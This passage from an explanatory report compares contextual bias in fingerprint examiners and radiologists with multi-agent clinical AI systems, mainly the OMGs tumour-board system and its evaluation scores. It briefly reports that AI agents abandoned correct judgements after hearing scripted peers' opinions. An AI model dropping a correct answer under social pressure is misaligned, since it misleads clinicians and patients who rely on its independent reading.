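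The study was tiny and had no control group. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners sometimes change their decisions even when nothing has biased them, so the story may not explain all four reversals. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a later experiment in which examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, which is still worrying but far below four in five.

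Context can make examiners less willing to declare a match, as well as more willing. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), a study of examiners who check a colleague's conclusion, found this reluctance among experts. Context affected people with no training more strongly.

*Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (Cooper and Meterko, 2020) reviewed 29 studies, 11 of them on fingerprints, and found evidence that examiners' conclusions can change when they learn about the suspect, the crime or an earlier examiner's decision. It recommends keeping irrelevant information from examiners, controlling the order in which they receive the rest, and having a second examiner repeat the work without knowing the first result.

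### Which context a specialist needs

A distinction from the US National Commission on Forensic Science helps to reconcile the two fields. Let E be what the examiner observes, H the hypothesis that two prints came from the same finger, and A the alternative. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* defines contextual information, C, as relevant to the examiner's task if

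P(E | H, C) ≠ P(E | H) or P(E | A, C) ≠ P(E | A)

Context is relevant if it changes how likely the observation is under one of the hypotheses. The curve of the surface a print was left on is relevant because it distorts the pattern. A confession is irrelevant because it doesn't change how the print would look if the suspect left it, or if someone else did. It changes only the prior odds that the suspect was there, and the court will hear about it separately.

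By this definition, some of what helps radiologists is irrelevant to reading the scan. A cough makes pneumonia more likely before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a governance agent that also has the notes can take the cough into account. But a radiologist who knows where a foot hurts knows where to look for a faint fracture, and a governance agent can't supply that help once the report is finished.

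Under this definition, a designer can also change which context is relevant by changing the question. A POLE mutation is highly relevant to a pathology agent that has to judge how dangerous a tumour is, but much less relevant to one that only has to report the grade. EndoGov's pathology agent reports mainly tissue type and grade, so withholding the molecular result from it is easier to justify.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how Bill Thompson used a model to show that irrelevant information can lead examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, markedly raising the risk of convicting an innocent person. He was replying to some forensic experts' argument that any extra context makes decisions more accurate.

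### Recording a judgement before revealing the context

Forensic scientists have developed a procedure between full separation and open sharing, called linear sequential unmasking. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains that the order of information matters because whatever an examiner sees first creates expectations about the rest. For a fingerprint, the procedure works roughly like this:

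1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. Other relevant information follows only if the examiner needs it, starting with the most objective and least biasing.
4. The examiner logs any revision beside the original judgement, with the reason for it.

Irrelevant information, such as the suspect's criminal record, never reaches the examiner. Dror also recommends "compartmentalization", in which people who handle one line of evidence don't see findings from the others unless they need them. This is nearly the same as epistemic independence, and he recommends it partly to avoid double counting. If a DNA examiner knows that a witness has identified the suspect, a jury may count that identification twice, once from the witness and once through the DNA report.

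In April 2024, an Oregon judge accepted part of this argument and refused to let prosecutors say that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusion, because the second examiner had known the conclusion before starting.

There is less evidence that such procedures improve decisions than that context can bias them. In *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, Pena concludes that the study's blinding and redaction procedures need more research, including tests with expert examiners.

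A radiology experiment in the review by Castillo and colleagues also suggests that context helps less when it comes late. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. Their AUC was 0.675 with no history, 0.693 when the history came after they had viewed the X-ray, and 0.745 when it came before. The late history provided only about a quarter of the benefit, and that gain wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps the early history directed the readers' search, and the late history came after they had stopped looking.

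### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

The human evidence probably carries over to AI agents in two respects. Like human specialists, AI agents can abandon a correct judgement after learning what someone else thinks, as the experiments with scripted AI peers showed. A report that includes another source's evidence also creates the same arithmetic problem whether a person or a program wrote it.

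AI agents are easier to manage in other ways. Most of the radiology studies left weeks or months between the two readings so that readers would forget the first. A language model can start a new call with no memory of the last one, so a system can get a sealed reading of a slide and a separate reading with the full history within minutes. It could then give both to the governance agent, marked as two readings of the same evidence. That might avoid the drawback of late context, because the second call would have the history before it received the image.

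A designer can also leave information out of a program's prompt, which is more reliable than asking a person to disregard it. Dror and colleagues told their examiners to ignore the story about the FBI, but most of them apparently couldn't.

But the human studies rely on advantages that AI agents may lack. Two examiners differ in training and habits, while two agents may be copies of one model and share its mistakes. Radiologists also seem to combine notes and images better than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did in the chest X-ray tests with swapped texts. A wrong history could harm such a model's reading more than a radiologist's, and the model's reading with the history might do little more than repeat the notes.

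The comparison fails altogether for specialists that don't interpret anything, such as EndoGov's molecular agent when it copies a test result.

### OMGs, a tumour board of agents

Hospitals already have a human version of the specialist-and-governance design. At a multidisciplinary meeting, or tumour board, radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and cancer doctors review a patient together and agree on a plan. *OMGs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system that imitates these meetings for ovarian tumours. The paper comes mainly from hospitals in and around Shanghai and from Microsoft Research Asia.

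OMGs has five agents: an oncologist, a radiologist, a pathologist, a nuclear medicine physician and a chair. Each specialist receives only the records relevant to its role and first writes an assessment without the others' input. In the limited discussion that follows, agents speak only if they notice a conflict, a safety concern, missing information or new evidence that could change the decision. The chair then settles any disagreements and writes the recommendation. This is fairly close to sequential unmasking, because each specialist records a first judgement before any discussion starts.

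Experts scored the recommendations from 1 to 5 on safety, fit to the patient (personalization), evidence, practicality (actionability) and robustness. The overall score is the average of the five, unless safety is below 3, in which case the overall score can't exceed the safety score. Three specialists who didn't know which system had written each recommendation scored 253 past cases from one Shanghai hospital:

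| Version | What it received | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | A structured case summary | 2.84 |
| Single agent | The summary, plus guidelines and research | 3.31 |
| Single agent | All of that, plus the full clinical reports and matching trials | 3.98 |
| OMGs | The same as the best-informed single agent | 4.27 |

Few clinical studies separate the effect of better inputs from the effect of a better team this clearly. The first and last rows differ by 1.43 points. Better inputs account for 1.14 of these, and moving from one agent to a team adds the other 0.29. Nearly half of the 0.29 comes from robustness, which rose from 3.72 to 4.37, while the scores for evidence and personalization each rose by only 0.15.

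Even the 0.29-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the team also added discussion and a chair, and probably much more computation. OMGs used a median of about 135,000 tokens per case, and Zhang and colleagues don't list token count among the things they held constant. The choice of language model mattered more than the team did. In a later test on 100 of the cases, OMGs scored 4.45 with GPT-5.1 and between 2.61 and 4.14 with other models.

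### How OMGs compared with doctors

For those 100 cases, Zhang and colleagues also assembled a new panel of senior doctors with the same five roles. The panel hadn't taken part in the original meetings and didn't see the system's answers. A separate group of experts scored both sets of recommendations without knowing which set came from the system.

| | OMGs | Panel of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.56 | 4.74 |
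| Personalization | 4.26 | 4.76 |
| Evidence | 4.57 | 3.92 |
| Actionability | 4.18 | 4.88 |
| Robustness | 4.70 | 4.37 |
| Overall | 4.45 | 4.53 |

The overall scores are close, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the five types of case. But the evidence score depends partly on traceable citations, which a program with a search tool can supply more easily than doctors in a meeting. Without that category, the doctors lead by 4.69 to 4.43. Patients would probably care more about the categories in which the doctors did better.

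The prospective part of the study covered 59 consecutive patients at three Shanghai hospitals. OMGs produced a recommendation for each patient, and experts compared it with the real meeting's conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had decided in advance to count an average difference within half a point as equivalent, and the difference stayed within that margin at every hospital, even allowing for statistical uncertainty. The margin is generous, though, because the best single agent had trailed OMGs by only 0.29 points in the first test and might have passed too.

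At the largest hospital, which supplied 39 of the patients, OMGs scored lower than the real meetings on safety (4.51 against 4.87) and actionability (4.31 against 4.79). The clinicians treating these patients never saw OMGs' recommendations, so the study is prospective only in that it collected new cases as they arrived.

In the last part, 12 doctors wrote a plan for each case, then saw the OMGs output and could revise their plan. Six were trainees at specialist hospitals and six worked at smaller hospitals. The doctors' scores rose, especially for evidence and robustness. Recording the first plan was a good choice, but every doctor worked in the same order, and no comparison group reviewed its plans again without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from having more time. Doctors could also paste in the system's text, which was already likely to score well on the same scale. Zhang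 and colleagues acknowledge that future trials will have to separate the effect of the AI from the effects of repetition and anchoring on an earlier answer.

### Two projects without measured results

The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* announces TrustedMDT, which has three main agents. One summarises the patient's records, one works out the cancer's stage and one drafts a treatment plan. Each directs its own team of smaller agents. The main agents are divided by task rather than modality, and the summarising agent reads radiology, pathology and biomarker results together.

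The system is meant to help with a shortage of time. The announcement cites a Cancer Research UK review which found that teams often have less than two minutes to discuss a patient, and that missing information postpones 7% of cases. The pilot has approval for two phases. The first compares the system's output with experts' decisions on anonymous cases, and the second tries it in simulated meetings with Oxford clinicians. The announcement gives no results, and neither phase would show whether patients do better. The university says the system needs further evaluation before anyone can consider it safe for clinical practice.

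TrustedMDT runs on Microsoft's *Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, which connects agents for images, pathology, genetic data and notes and makes them available in Microsoft Teams. In its announcement, Microsoft promises that the software will reduce hours of analysis to minutes, and says that Stanford, Johns Hopkins, Providence Genomics and UW Health are "exploring" it, which could mean anything from a demonstration to daily use. The announcement gives no measurements of speed, accuracy or patient outcomes.

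### Conflicts and patient outcomes

None of these three sources reports whether patients lived longer, had fewer side effects or avoided unnecessary treatment. The main measure for both OMGs and the gastrointestinal system is what experts think of a written recommendation. Expert review can reveal a dangerous plan, but it can't show that an unusual plan would have worked better than the one the experts preferred.

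The main results for OMGs also don't include how often the pathology and radiology agents disagreed, which of them the chair followed, or how often the chair was right. They do suggest that the system handles conflicting evidence less well. Recommendations with a middling safety score of 3 consistently involved unclear diagnoses, contradictory records or unconfirmed limits on treatment. In the prospective cases, safety and actionability scores were slightly lower in complex cases with ambiguous or conflicting information.

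Clinical evidence is also scarce outside tumour boards. In a short review of clinical AI agents published in November, Ardic (2026) finds that most evidence still comes from technical tests, early prototypes and conceptual papers, and that relatively few studies have evaluated the agents prospectively in routine care.

OMGs already stores most of the records needed to study conflicts: each specialist's first assessment, the reason for every intervention in the discussion, and the chair's decision. A hospital could use those logs to measure how often discussion helped or harmed. To find out whether the final decisions were better for patients, the hospital would have to let doctors use the recommendations for some patients and not others, then follow both groups.
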